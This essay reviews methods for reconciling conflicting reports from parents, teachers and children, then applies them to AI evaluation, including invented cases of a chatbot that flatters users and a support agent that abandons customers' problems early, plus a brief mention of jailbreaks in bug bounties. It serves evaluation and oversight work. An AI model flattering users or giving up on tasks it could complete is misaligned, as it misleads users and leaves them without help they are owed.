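The results change a great deal when informants share errors. Suppose each informant is as accurate as before, but for half of the children all three repeat one opinion, perhaps because they have talked, and for the other half they judge independently. The false alarm rate of the "all" rule rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the proportion of flagged children who have the problem falls from 92 to 30 per cent. The "any" rule finds 77 per cent of affected children instead of 94. If the informants always repeated one opinion, every rule would give the same result as asking one person.

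This is a particular danger with AI judges that are copies of one model, like the observers in Huang and Hadfi's experiment. Even with independent informants, the "any" rule becomes useless as their number grows. If ten independent evaluators each wrongly flag a good model 10 per cent of the time, at least one of them will flag it 65 per cent of the time. When a product has millions of users, somebody will always report a fault.

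The calculation also assumes that a child has the problem either in every setting or in none. If Robby is aggressive only at school, his parents have not missed anything by reporting good behaviour at home. The "any" and "all" rules then partly define the problem differently, so comparing their sensitivity is not enough to choose between them.

### Latent variable models

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from things they can observe. In the simplest model for several informants, each report depends on the child's level of a trait and on everything else that affected the report:

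xᵢ = λᵢη + uᵢ

Here η is the trait, λᵢ is how closely informant i's report follows it, and uᵢ is the remainder. If all scores are on a standard scale and the remainders are independent, the correlation between two informants is the product of their two λs. With three informants, one can therefore calculate each λ from the correlations:

λ²(parent) = r(parent, teacher) × r(parent, youth) / r(teacher, youth)

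Suppose that parents' reports correlate at .30 with teachers' reports and with youths' reports, and that teachers' and youths' reports correlate at .20 with each other. The parent's λ is √(.30 × .30 / .20), or .67, and the other two are .45. The model gives the parent's report the most weight because that report correlates most strongly with the others.

But informants can agree for reasons other than the trait. Suppose parents and youths discuss the questionnaire, and the correlation between their reports rises from .30 to .45. The parent's λ rises to .82, as if the parent had become more accurate, and the teacher's falls to .37, although the teacher has done nothing differently. A similar problem arises when a researcher has reports only from the mother and father, because their agreement may reflect how the child behaves in general or just at home.

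The remainder u is just as hard to interpret, because it contains random error, the informant's bias and any behaviour that only this informant saw. More elaborate models use several scales from each informant to separate what is consistently peculiar to the teacher's reports from random error, but they cannot separate the teacher's prejudices from the child's behaviour in class. *Measuring Context-Specific and Cross-Contextual Components of Hierarchical Constructs* (2011) contrasts two research traditions, one attributing discrepancies to the setting and the other to biased raters. Because the models cannot separate these two explanations, researchers in both traditions can fit similar models to the same data.

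### What a difference score forces on the data

A difference score, one report minus the other, can predict an outcome even when disagreement is irrelevant. It also builds in an assumption that few of the researchers who use it would defend. Let C be the child's report of conflict at home, P the parent's report of it, and Y the child's depression:

Y = b₀ + b(C − P) = b₀ + bC − bP

The two reports must have equal and opposite weights. If one more point of conflict reported by the child raises predicted depression by 0.3, one more point reported by the parent has to lower it by 0.3. Normally we would expect more depression when either of them reports more conflict.

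The remedy is to give each report its own weight, Y = b₀ + b₁C + b₂P, and then test whether b₁ = −b₂. Edwards (1994), in *Regression Analysis as an Alternative to Difference Scores*, points out that the equation with the difference is only a special case of this freer one, so it cannot capture anything that the freer one misses. In his own data on the gap between the jobs people had and the jobs they wanted, removing the restrictions nearly tripled the variance explained in job satisfaction. (A freer equation always fits the sample at least as well, so some increase was inevitable, which is why he recommends a formal test.)

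Squaring the difference treats disagreement in either direction alike, but it constrains the weights more tightly. Since (C − P)² = C² − 2CP + P², the weights on C², CP and P² must be in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, and the separate effects of C and P must be zero.

Laird and De Los Reyes (2012), in *Testing Informant Discrepancies as Predictors of Early Adolescent Psychopathology*, tested these restrictions using reports from 218 American mothers and their children, most of them aged 11, to predict the children's antisocial behaviour and depression. The reports covered five subjects, including mother-child conflict and the child's rule-breaking. The restrictions made the fit significantly worse in 16 of 20 tests. In the other four, the restrictions had no effects to distort because none of the restricted weights differed from zero.

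Mothers' reports of conflict correlated with antisocial behaviour at .23 and children's at .33, but the difference between the two reports correlated with it at only .05. Subtracting one report from the other cancelled most of their information about antisocial behaviour, because both correlated positively with it.

Laird and De Los Reyes did find evidence that some combinations of reports matter. Antisocial behaviour was highest when mother and child both reported a lot of rule-breaking. Depression was highest when the child reported a lot of rule-breaking and the mother reported little. Five of their 18 tests for such combinations were significant, when chance would produce about one. But four of the five involved curved relationships, which can depend heavily on a few families with extreme scores. The children also reported their own antisocial behaviour and depression. The results are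 a stronger reason to test particular combinations further than to adopt a general rule about disagreement.

Researchers have tried to improve the difference score in other ways. *Examining parent and youth experiences of familism* describes studies that add the average of the two reports as a second predictor. This lets each report have its own weight but still assumes straight-line effects, so it would not detect a disagreement that matters only when one report is very high. *Latent difference score modeling* (2018) subtracts latent variables instead of raw scores, but even a perfectly measured difference gives the two reports equal and opposite weights if it is the only predictor.

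A clinic can still subtract a teacher's score from a mother's to see how far apart the two reports are. But it is a mistake to use the difference as if it were a third piece of information about the child.

### The Satellite Model

Averages and simple latent variable models keep what the informants share and discard their differences. Kraemer, Measelle and colleagues (2003), in *A New Approach to Integrating Data From Multiple Informants*, proposed choosing informants so that those differences can be interpreted. Their approach is known as the Satellite Model, after satellite navigation. A receiver cannot work out its location from several satellites in the same place, and a psychologist likewise learns little from several informants who share one position. In their view, the choice of informants matters more than the number.

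The model treats each report as the sum of four parts:

report = trait + context + perspective + error

The trait is what the child is like across settings and observers. To separate it from context and perspective, the researcher first draws a grid. The contexts should be broad, should not overlap and should affect the behaviour as differently as possible. The perspectives should differ in the same way. For a school-age child the grid might be:

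| | Self | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Child | Mother |
| Away from home | Child | Teacher |

The researcher then chooses informants so that any two contexts have been seen from a common perspective, and any two perspectives cover a common context. Kraemer and colleagues call this mixing and matching. The mother and the teacher share a perspective but differ in context, while the mother and the child share a context but differ in perspective.

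Filling every cell of a grid with c contexts and p perspectives would take c × p informants, but mixing and matching needs only c + p − 1, enough to fill one complete row and one complete column. The row has p cells and the column has c, and they share one cell. A three-by-three grid therefore needs five informants instead of nine.

Even with enough informants, a clinic may not cover the right combinations of context and perspective. Suppose it collects reports from a mother, a father, a teacher and a clinician, and sorts perspectives into family and non-family. Both parents are family members who see the child at home, and the other two are outsiders who see the child elsewhere. The four informants cover only two combinations, and context and perspective always change together. If the parents' reports differ from the others', the clinic can't tell whether the setting or the family relationship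 is responsible.

Relabelling the perspectives as male and female could save the design only if the informant's sex affects how they see the behaviour. With these labels, if most of the teachers are women, the mother and the teacher share a perspective, the mother and the father share a context, and three of the cells have an informant. The design would then satisfy the rule even if sex had no effect, but in that case the researcher would learn nothing from the relabelling.

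Once the informants have reported independently on many children, the researcher uses principal component analysis to turn the three reports on each child into three new scores, each a weighted sum of the reports. The analysis sets the weights so that the first score captures as much of the variation among the children as possible. The second captures as much as possible of what remains and is uncorrelated with the first, and the third captures the rest.

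With well-chosen informants, the three scores, or components, should look like this:

- trait: all three reports have weights with the same sign
- context: the mother's and the teacher's reports have opposite signs
- perspective: the child's report has the opposite sign from both adults' reports

The mathematics does not guarantee this pattern, and Kraemer and colleagues take its absence as a sign that the choice of informants broke the rules. They report that in several data sets, informants chosen by the rules gave a more reliable and valid measure of the trait. But the right pattern of signs does not prove that the context score measures context, and psychologists used the labels for nearly twenty years without checking them thoroughly.

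### A test of the three components

The 2022 study by Charamut and colleagues was the first to check all three labels against outside measures. It included 134 American adolescents aged 14 or 15, of whom 45 came for an assessment of social anxiety. Each took part in role-plays, a conversation and a short speech with young research staff who acted as unfamiliar peers. The adolescents, their parents and untrained people who watched videos of these tasks all filled in the same six questionnaires, on social anxiety and related matters such as depression and avoidance.

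The analysis produced the expected signs on every questionnaire, but the sizes of the numbers varied. These are the correlations between each component and each informant's report on two of the six:

| Questionnaire and component | Adolescent | Parent | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction anxiety: trait | .79 | .74 | .68 |
| Social interaction anxiety: context | −.15 | −.49 | .71 |
| Social interaction anxiety: perspective | −.59 | .46 | .19 |
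| Fear of negative evaluation: trait | .83 | .77 | .17 |
| Fear of negative evaluation: context | .16 | −.38 | .94 |
| Fear of negative evaluation: perspective | −.53 | .50 | .29 |

For social interaction anxiety, the trait score reflects all three informants about equally, as Kraemer and colleagues intended. For fear of negative evaluation, the trait score mostly reflects the family's shared opinion, and the context score is almost the same as the observer's report. The depression questionnaire gave nearly the same result. An observer watching a 20-minute video may have little idea whether a stranger is depressed.

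Charamut and colleagues added up each component across the six questionnaires and compared the totals with three outside measures, including trained raters' judgements of the adolescents' anxiety and social skills in the tasks. The trait score explained 26 per cent of the variance in the anxiety ratings, and the context score explained a further 6 per cent. For social skills, the trait score explained 23 per cent and the context score a further 8 per cent. The perspective score was unrelated to either rating, as the researchers had predicted.

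The other two measures were parent-reported conflict at home and how tense the adolescents felt at rest. As the researchers had also predicted, conflict was related to both the context and perspective scores. They had expected tension to be related to the perspective score. It was, but it was more closely related to the trait score, which they explained only after seeing the result.

These results support the model, but each outside measure was connected to one of the informants. The trained raters judged the same kind of behaviour in the same tasks that the untrained observers had watched. Parents reported the conflict, and adolescents reported their own tension. The components could therefore have predicted these measures partly because a person's reports tend to agree with each other, and with those of others who watched the same events. A stronger test would use the context score to predict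 something new, such as a teacher's record of which pupils avoid group work.

The extra 6 and 8 per cent are also improvements over the trait score alone, not over the three reports kept separate. On any one questionnaire, the three components contain the same information as the three reports, because one can calculate either set from the other. A prediction that gives each component its own weight is therefore as accurate as one that gives each report its own weight, though the components may be easier to interpret.

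### Separate ratings against complex models

Aitken, Plamondon and colleagues, in *Systematic Integration of Multi-Informant Externalizing Ratings in Clinical Settings*, asked whether complicated ways of combining reports are worth the trouble. They used records of 2,264 young people aged 6 to 18 whom doctors and others had referred to a Canadian mental health hospital. The researchers combined ratings of attention problems, rule-breaking and aggression from parents, teachers and the young people in five ways:

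- taking the highest rating on each scale and averaging the results
- keeping one score per informant
- estimating a latent factor for externalising problems, with the parent as the point of reference, and separate factors for what only teachers or youths reported
- using the same latent factors but allowing for age and sex
- also allowing the individual scales to work differently by age and sex

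They then compared how well the five methods predicted three signs of severity. Separate scores were clearly the best at predicting how much the problems impaired the young person's life, and the highest rating was the worst. All the methods did about equally well at predicting whether a person had more than one diagnosis and how many clinical visits they made, but none explained much of the variation.

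Different informants mattered for different outcomes, so a rule that always dropped the same informant would have lost useful information. Parents' and teachers' ratings predicted having several diagnoses, but young people's own ratings did not. Teachers' ratings added nothing to the prediction of the number of visits, while young people's ratings counted about as much as their parents' (standardised weights of .12 and .10).

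The clear advantage of separate scores depends on one outcome, impairment, which parents had rated. Parents' ratings of behaviour had a weight of .67 in predicting it, against .11 for teachers' ratings and .04 for the young people's, so a method that left the parents' score intact was obviously likely to do better. The latent model also fitted the data rather poorly by the usual standards, and Aitken and colleagues acknowledge that other latent models might do better.

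This study did not test the Satellite Model, so it does not conflict with the findings of Charamut and colleagues. It suggests that a complex method of combining reports is worth using only if it works better than a simpler one. A clinic that keeps three separate scores loses no information and needs no special software. However, the separate scores predicted well in an equation that had estimated the best weight for each from thousands of cases, and a clinician assessing one child has to guess those weights. The Satellite Model is also hard to apply to a single child because, as Charamut and colleagues note, nobody has yet produced the norms a clinician would need to interpret its scores.

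### The grid applied to an AI model

Nobody appears to have used the Satellite Model to evaluate AI, so this example is an illustration with invented scores. Developers, auditors and users fit fairly naturally into a grid of two contexts and two perspectives:

| | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Developer's test | Third-party audit |
| Live use | Production monitoring | User report |

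Production monitoring means the developer's own checks on conversations with real users. Without it, there are still three informants, the minimum for a grid of this size. The auditor's position is the most useful because it shares a context with the developer and a perspective with the users.

Suppose a developer, a user and an auditor each rate how much a chatbot flatters people, from 0 (never) to 10 (constantly). The user's score minus the auditor's estimates the effect of context, because both are outsiders but only the user saw live use. The developer's score minus the auditor's estimates the effect of perspective, because both ran tests but only the developer is an insider.

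| Developer | Audit | Users | Context: users − audit | Perspective: developer − audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | +4 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 | −5 |

In both cases the users' score is 5 points above the developer's, so only the audit distinguishes them. When the developer, auditor and users give scores of 2, 3 and 7, the two testers nearly agree, and the chatbot seems to flatter people more in live use than in tests. When the scores are 2, 7 and 7, the outside auditor also found the flattery in a test, which suggests that the developer's standards or methods explain its low score.

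The Claude Code dispute of 2026 might have looked like the first case, with the harness as the main difference in context. From an estimate of +4, Anthropic would have known to compare the product with the bare model, but not which of the three changes to reverse.

### What could make the reading wrong

An unreliable audit would make both estimates wrong. The developer's and users' scores set the gap of 5 points, and the audit score determines how it is divided between context and perspective. If the auditor in the first case should have scored the chatbot 5 instead of 3, the estimate for context falls from +4 to +2 and the estimate for perspective changes from −1 to −3. Even with good measurements, small estimates are weak evidence. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, each difference has a standard error of about 1.4, so a perspective estimate of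 −1 could easily be due to chance.

The grid's labels are also crude. Auditors and users are both outsiders, but an auditor is usually trained to look for flattery, and a user may enjoy it. If users give the chatbot a low score for flattery because they like being praised, the subtraction will make it look better in live use than in tests. The developer and the auditor may both run tests, but the grid would count any differences in the version they tested, the prompts they chose and their access to the product's safeguards as differences in perspective.

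The parties also need to use the same scale and the same definition of flattery. Otherwise, a difference of −5 may reflect only their different definitions. Scoring each other's transcripts before calculating differences would reveal this problem.

With only three informants, the arithmetic also assumes that context and perspective simply add up. Insiders and outsiders may judge a test in much the same way but live conversations quite differently. Production monitoring fills the fourth cell and makes it possible to check. If D, A, M and U are the scores from the developer's test, the audit, monitoring and users, the effects add up when U − A equals M − D, so that this quantity is zero:

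U − A − M + D

In the first case, D is 2, A is 3 and U is 7. If monitoring gives a score of 6, the result is 0. Insiders and outsiders both find the chatbot 4 points worse in live use than in tests, which makes a real change in its behaviour more believable. If monitoring gives 2, the result is 4. Insiders see no change between tests and live use, so either the monitoring misses the flattery or users judge live use by a standard that the auditor did not apply in the test. Reading the same live conversations together would help the two sides find out which. This check needs more precise scores than the simple differences do because it combines four measurements. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the result has a standard error of 2.

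Monitoring is useful as a fourth report only if it is independent of the other three. A developer that measures flattery by counting thumbs-up ratings is collecting the users' opinion again. OpenAI partly did this in its A/B test of GPT-4o.

The grid leaves out the model's own account, although the child's account is central to the original. One could add a column for it, but Kraemer and colleagues require every informant to be reliable and at least slightly valid. The models' questionnaire answers in Contreras's study clearly met only the first condition.

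Subtracting one chatbot's scores is also much simpler than applying the full Satellite Model, which uses principal component analysis. That analysis needs correlations between informants' scores, which can't be calculated from a single chatbot. Researchers would need scores from all three informants on many AI systems. Only a few dozen systems are important enough to attract all three, and chance could easily distort results from so small a sample. When the three correlations between informants are nearly equal, a small change in the data can mix the context and perspective components together.

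Scoring many behaviours, such as flattery, invented facts and needless refusals, would provide more data. But a 3 for flattery and a 3 for invented facts are comparable only if both are on a common scale, and building that scale would itself require scores from many models. Thirty models scored on five behaviours each would provide 150 rows of data but far fewer than 150 independent cases.

A component analysis would also miss any leniency that developers share when scoring their own models, which is one of the things outsiders most want to know about. The analysis usually begins by putting each informant's scores on a standard scale with an average of zero. If every developer scored its own models 3 points too leniently, this step would remove those 3 points. Subtracting other informants' scores from the developers' scores on a common scale would still show the leniency.

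## Deciding what to do when reports conflict

A clinician still has to decide what to treat, however she scores three conflicting reports on a child. Hawley and Weisz found in *Child, Parent, and Therapist (Dis)Agreement on Target Problems in Outpatient Therapy* that most parents, children and therapists did not agree on even one problem to treat. They also recorded whose problems the therapists chose. They interviewed 315 children and their parents separately, soon after intake at eight clinics in Los Angeles, and took the therapists' goals from clinic records.

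### Whose account clinicians follow

About 76 per cent of therapists shared at least one specific goal with the parent, and 53 per cent shared one with the child. Parents named more kinds of problem, so they had more chances of a match. The gap is smaller after allowing for this. Therapists took up 37 per cent of the problems parents named and 27 per cent of those children named.

The preference also depended on the problem. For anxiety and low mood, attention problems, and trouble with other children, the therapists' goals were related to the parents' reports but not the children's. For family stress, they were related only to the children's reports. Family problems were named by 19 per cent of parents, compared with 39 per cent of children and 48 per cent of therapists. For aggression, the goals were related to both parents' and children's reports. Therapists did not generally give more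 weight to older children's reports, or less to those of parents with many psychological symptoms.

A therapist who agrees with a parent is not necessarily taking sides, because the therapist may have reached the same conclusion independently. But De Los Reyes, Talbott and colleagues (2022) also conclude, in *The Needs-to-Goals Gap*, that professionals' decisions often reflect a single informant's report even when several reports are available. The title refers to the gap between a young person's needs, which may differ between home and school, and the goals that a service sets.

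Clinicians may have reasons for choosing one informant. *Informant Discrepancies in Judgments About Change During Mental Health Treatments* (2020) reports four experiments in which laypeople and clinicians judged whether treatment had worked. They trusted informants who they thought had insight into the particular disorder. Aitken and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that clinicians rely largely on parents. But in *Improving the Quality of Children's Mental Health Care with Progress Measures*, therapists who watched and scored parents and children live found those scores more credible than the parents' questionnaires, partly because they thought stress affected the parents' answers.

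Ignoring one party can lead families to leave therapy. Hawley and Weisz cite a study in which nearly a third of parents ended their child's therapy partly because the therapist "talked about the wrong problems". A therapist could instead include one of the parent's problems and one of the child's in the plan, at the risk of treating neither well.

### Who decides about an AI model

A therapist who weighs conflicting reports from a parent and a child is a third party. But when users and a developer disagree about an AI model, the developer is usually one of the informants and also decides whether anything is wrong. Only the developer can change the model, although customers can leave and regulators can sometimes intervene.

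The developer also decides which reports to accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle outsiders' reports of security flaws. Of these companies, 36 per cent had no channel for such reports and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that covered AI flaws, 91 per cent accepted reports of breaches of ordinary security goals, but only 45 per cent accepted reports of harmful output and 17 per cent accepted reports of hallucination. Yet most of the 320 public incidents that they linked to these companies concerned the content of models' answers.

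These policies are for security researchers, so a company that excludes hallucination from its programme may still collect complaints about it through a thumbs-down button. But users who click that button can't expect the procedure that researchers can often expect when they report a security flaw, or the payment that researchers sometimes get.

Some developers have widened their reporting programmes. In March 2026, OpenAI began accepting reports of serious safety or abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its restrictions) don't qualify if they only produce rude language or easily found information. OpenAI's own teams sort the submissions. These limits keep the teams from being overwhelmed by minor reports, but they also let the company decide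 which reports count as minor.

### One report for several recipients

Outsiders who find a flaw often don't know where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. One system had 7 fields to fill in and another had 53. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

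Most of the forms asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or for how the reporter had accessed it. Developers told the researchers that they need both details. For example, "Claude" can mean any of several models, with or without extended reasoning, used on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. A developer who tests the wrong combination may look for the fault in good faith and not find it.

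Longpre and colleagues built a form for reporting these details. It covers any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm or involves an attacker, following work that Longpre and others published in 2025. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and early answers determine which later questions appear. The reporter can download the report or send it to several developers, security bodies and databases at once. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face advised on the design, as did CERT and MITRE, two established coordinators of software security reports.

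By mid-2026 there was a working demonstration of a shared reporting form, and several organisations had committed to receiving reports through it. Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws or developers to fix them faster. The recipient also still decides whether to act on a report, even when it is complete and well organised.

### Who writes the criteria

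Even a developer who takes a complaint seriously needs criteria for judging it. Two studies from the University of Notre Dame examined how teams agree on such criteria.

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed three developers for 12 weeks as they built a chatbot to advise university teachers. Szymanski worked as a member of the team, observed it for about 71 hours, and interviewed the developers and the teaching experts who helped them. The developers drafted criteria for good advice that an AI judge would apply, and pairs of experts revised them in three 90-minute workshops. Several experts found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot. They could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the judge's scores, so most of their changes were small.

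The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the work was so tedious that the developers took it over. They felt they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. This meant the developers were grading their own chatbot by their own idea of the experts' standards. That idea may have been accurate, and having both groups rate the same few dozen conversations would test it.

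They also considered dropping criteria on which most scores were perfect, since these did not separate their chatbot from a rival model. Dropping them makes sense for ranking two models, but not for maintaining a minimum standard. If a chatbot always protects confidential information, the team still needs to test whether it does so after each update.

*MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who had evaluated language models in teams. In their teams, experts supplied requirements, but a developer or project leader usually decided which ones to use. One participant complained that a team had chosen only criteria it thought the AI could meet. The two studies share two authors, and half the interviewees came from a single chatbot project, so the evidence is only suggestive and doesn't establish how teams work across the industry.

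Chiang and colleagues then built a tool in which people propose changes to criteria, test them on examples and vote. It sorts disagreements into five types:

- meaning: people read the wording differently
- mental model: they have different ideas of how the criteria will work
- information: one of them knows something the others don't
- goals: they want different results
- taste: they value different qualities

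The types are plausible but hard to tell apart. Two researchers independently classified 40 invented proposals. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was moderate for meaning (.48) and goals (.41), and close to 0 for the other three types.

Four teaching experts tried the tool for half an hour. They had similar training and agreed about almost everything, and the member with the power to reject proposals accepted them. The session is therefore weak evidence of how the tool would work in a real conflict. If even researchers cannot reliably classify a disagreement by reading about it, the parties to a dispute will need to test explanations against each other.

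### A dispute about a support agent

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI agent to answer customers. The agent can test a line, restart a router and issue a refund. Customers complain that it gives up early. In the developer's tests it rarely does, and in an outside audit it does well on short tasks but poorly on long ones. The case and its numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence of steps on a real dispute.

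The parties begin by checking whether they saw the same system. They list the date, model version, system prompt, tools and settings behind each report. They find that the auditor tested last month's version, so she repeats her tests on the current one. They also find that the live product stops the agent after ten uses of its tools, while the developer's test setup has no such limit. The limit is an obvious possible cause of the disagreement, but it may affect very few conversations.

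Next they compare definitions. The developer counts the agent as giving up early when it skips a step in its written instructions. Customers count any conversation that ends with the problem unsolved. The auditor asks whether a competent person would have tried something else. Each party can keep its definition, but writes it down with a few borderline examples.

Then they exchange material. The developer supplies 500 test transcripts and the broadband company supplies 500 live conversations, which it picks at random. (If it picked only conversations that had led to complaints, the agent would look terrible to everyone.) Developer staff, auditors and a panel of customers grade all 1,000 by their own definitions, without being told where each one came from. They judge that the agent gave up early in these shares of conversations:

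| Material | Developer's staff | Auditors | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Live conversations | 15% | 19% | 27% |

Customers give the highest figure for both kinds of material, which shows that their standards are stricter. But all three groups find the agent worse in live use, so stricter standards cannot be the whole explanation. The auditors could also grade the live conversations by the developer's written definition. If they got 15 per cent, the difference in definitions would explain why their own figure is higher. If they still got 19 per cent, the developer's staff might be applying their own definition leniently.

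The live conversations might look worse because customers' questions are harder than the test questions. To find out, the parties can replay customers' requests with simulated accounts, once in the test setup and once in the live product without the ten-use limit. They first write down what each explanation predicts, so that nobody can reinterpret the results. The developer's staff will do all the grading to keep the standard the same.

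| Explanation | Live requests in the test setup | Live requests in the product without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' requests are harder | About 15% | About 15% |
| The limit stops the agent | Much lower | Much lower |
| Something else in the live product is at fault | Much lower | About 15% |

Suppose the results are 6 and 7 per cent. The limit then explains most of the difference between live use and the tests.

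The replay does not show who was right about individual conversations. Customers said that the agent gave up early in 135 of the 500 live conversations, and the developer's staff said so in 75. If the customers' list includes all of the developer's, 60 are in dispute. An outside criterion could help, such as records of what happened when the broadband company's human staff took over. Suppose they solved 24 of the 60 cases with the same tools the agent had. The customers would then be right about at least those 24. In the other 36, the agent may have been right to stop, although the human staff may also have given up early.

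### Acting before everyone agrees

The developer does not need to wait for all this evidence before doing something. Let p be the probability that the limit is causing the problem, F the cost of a false alarm (changing the limit when it is harmless) and M the net cost of a miss (keeping it when it is harmful). Changing the limit has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

If raising the limit unnecessarily would waste £2,000 a month in computing, and keeping a harmful limit would lose £18,000 a month, the threshold for raising it is a 10 per cent probability that it is harmful (2,000 / 20,000). The customers' complaints and the audit's poor results on long tasks might justify raising the limit in the first week. A more expensive remedy, such as taking the agent offline, would need stronger evidence.

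The threshold also depends on whose costs count. If the broadband company and its customers bear £15,000 of the £18,000 loss, a developer that considers only its own £3,000 will wait until the probability is above 40 per cent. It can therefore be slow to act even when it judges the evidence fairly. A contract that made it pay for unsolved cases would change its decision more than another audit would.

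Acting on every complaint would produce constant false alarms, but a complaint can reasonably trigger a cheap check, such as reading 50 random conversations.

The parties may still disagree about the 36 cases that human staff could not solve with the agent's tools. A customer may feel that the agent has given up when it says "I can't help", even if it could not have done more. The developer can publish the figures under all three definitions, with the versions and dates, and say which cases remain in dispute. Buyers can then use the figure that suits their purpose. The developer has a reason to resist publishing them, since a competitor could quote the 27 per cent figure without the explanation. An auditor with the right to publish could release the figures instead.

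### What replay can separate

A parent and a teacher see a child in different contexts and from different perspectives, so researchers using the Satellite Model have to choose informants carefully to infer the effect of each. An evaluator with transcripts can vary context and perspective separately. When three groups grade the same conversation, they all see the same behaviour, so any difference in their grades comes from the graders. When one group grades the agent's responses to the same request in two setups, with enough repeats to average out chance, any difference in the grades comes from the setups.

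Psychologists can do the first of these when they have video, as in the laboratory studies of disruptive children, but they cannot do the second. A boy who has argued with his mother about homework remembers the argument, and nobody can return him to the moment before it and replace her with his teacher.

A panel member reading a transcript still has only the text, while the customer knew what she wanted and whether her internet worked the next day. Asking the original customers to grade their own conversations would recover some of this information, but they would know that their conversations were live and might remember being annoyed.

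Privacy is often the first practical obstacle. Szymanski's team wanted recordings of real consultations between teachers and experts, but gave up because recording could have discouraged teachers from coming and changed what they said. Instead, the team had 18 experts type replies to a program that simulated a teacher. This produced more than 130 conversations, but the experts found the questions repetitive and thought that short written answers left out much of their reasoning. An AI company usually has the logs, but may not have permission to show them to outsiders, and Anthropic restricts even its own engineers' access. Customers who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who refuse. Removing names and account details protects people, but can also delete the information that explains why the agent stopped.

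One replay is rarely enough, because an agent's behaviour varies randomly between runs. If an agent gives up on a customer's request 15 per cent of the time, a developer who tries the request once has an 85 per cent chance of seeing it work, so a single success tells the developer very little. Ten replays have about an 80 per cent chance of showing the fault at least once (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

Lost state is a harder problem, because the agent's behaviour depended on the customer's account, its memory of earlier chats and the results its tools returned that day. By the time of the replay, the line may be working and the refund paid. An evaluator can feed the agent the recorded tool results, but only for steps that the original agent took. This is especially limiting when the dispute is about whether the agent gave up too early, because an agent that persists will soon request a result that nobody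 recorded. Simulated accounts can supply one, but then the test depends on how realistic the simulation is.

The customer's later messages cause similar trouble because they respond to what the original agent said. One solution is to copy the conversation up to the point where the agent gave up and let each setup continue from there. Each setup then starts with the same history, but this would miss a fault that had derailed the conversation ten messages earlier.

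Finally, the old system may no longer exist. If the developer has replaced the model, changed the system prompt or ended an experiment on its servers, a replay that shows no fault may mean only that the fault has since gone. Developers could keep copies of each version and its settings for several months, which would be expensive for large models but much cheaper for prompts and configuration files. An evaluator would also need to know which copy to use, and a complaint that gives only the model's name is not enough to identify it.
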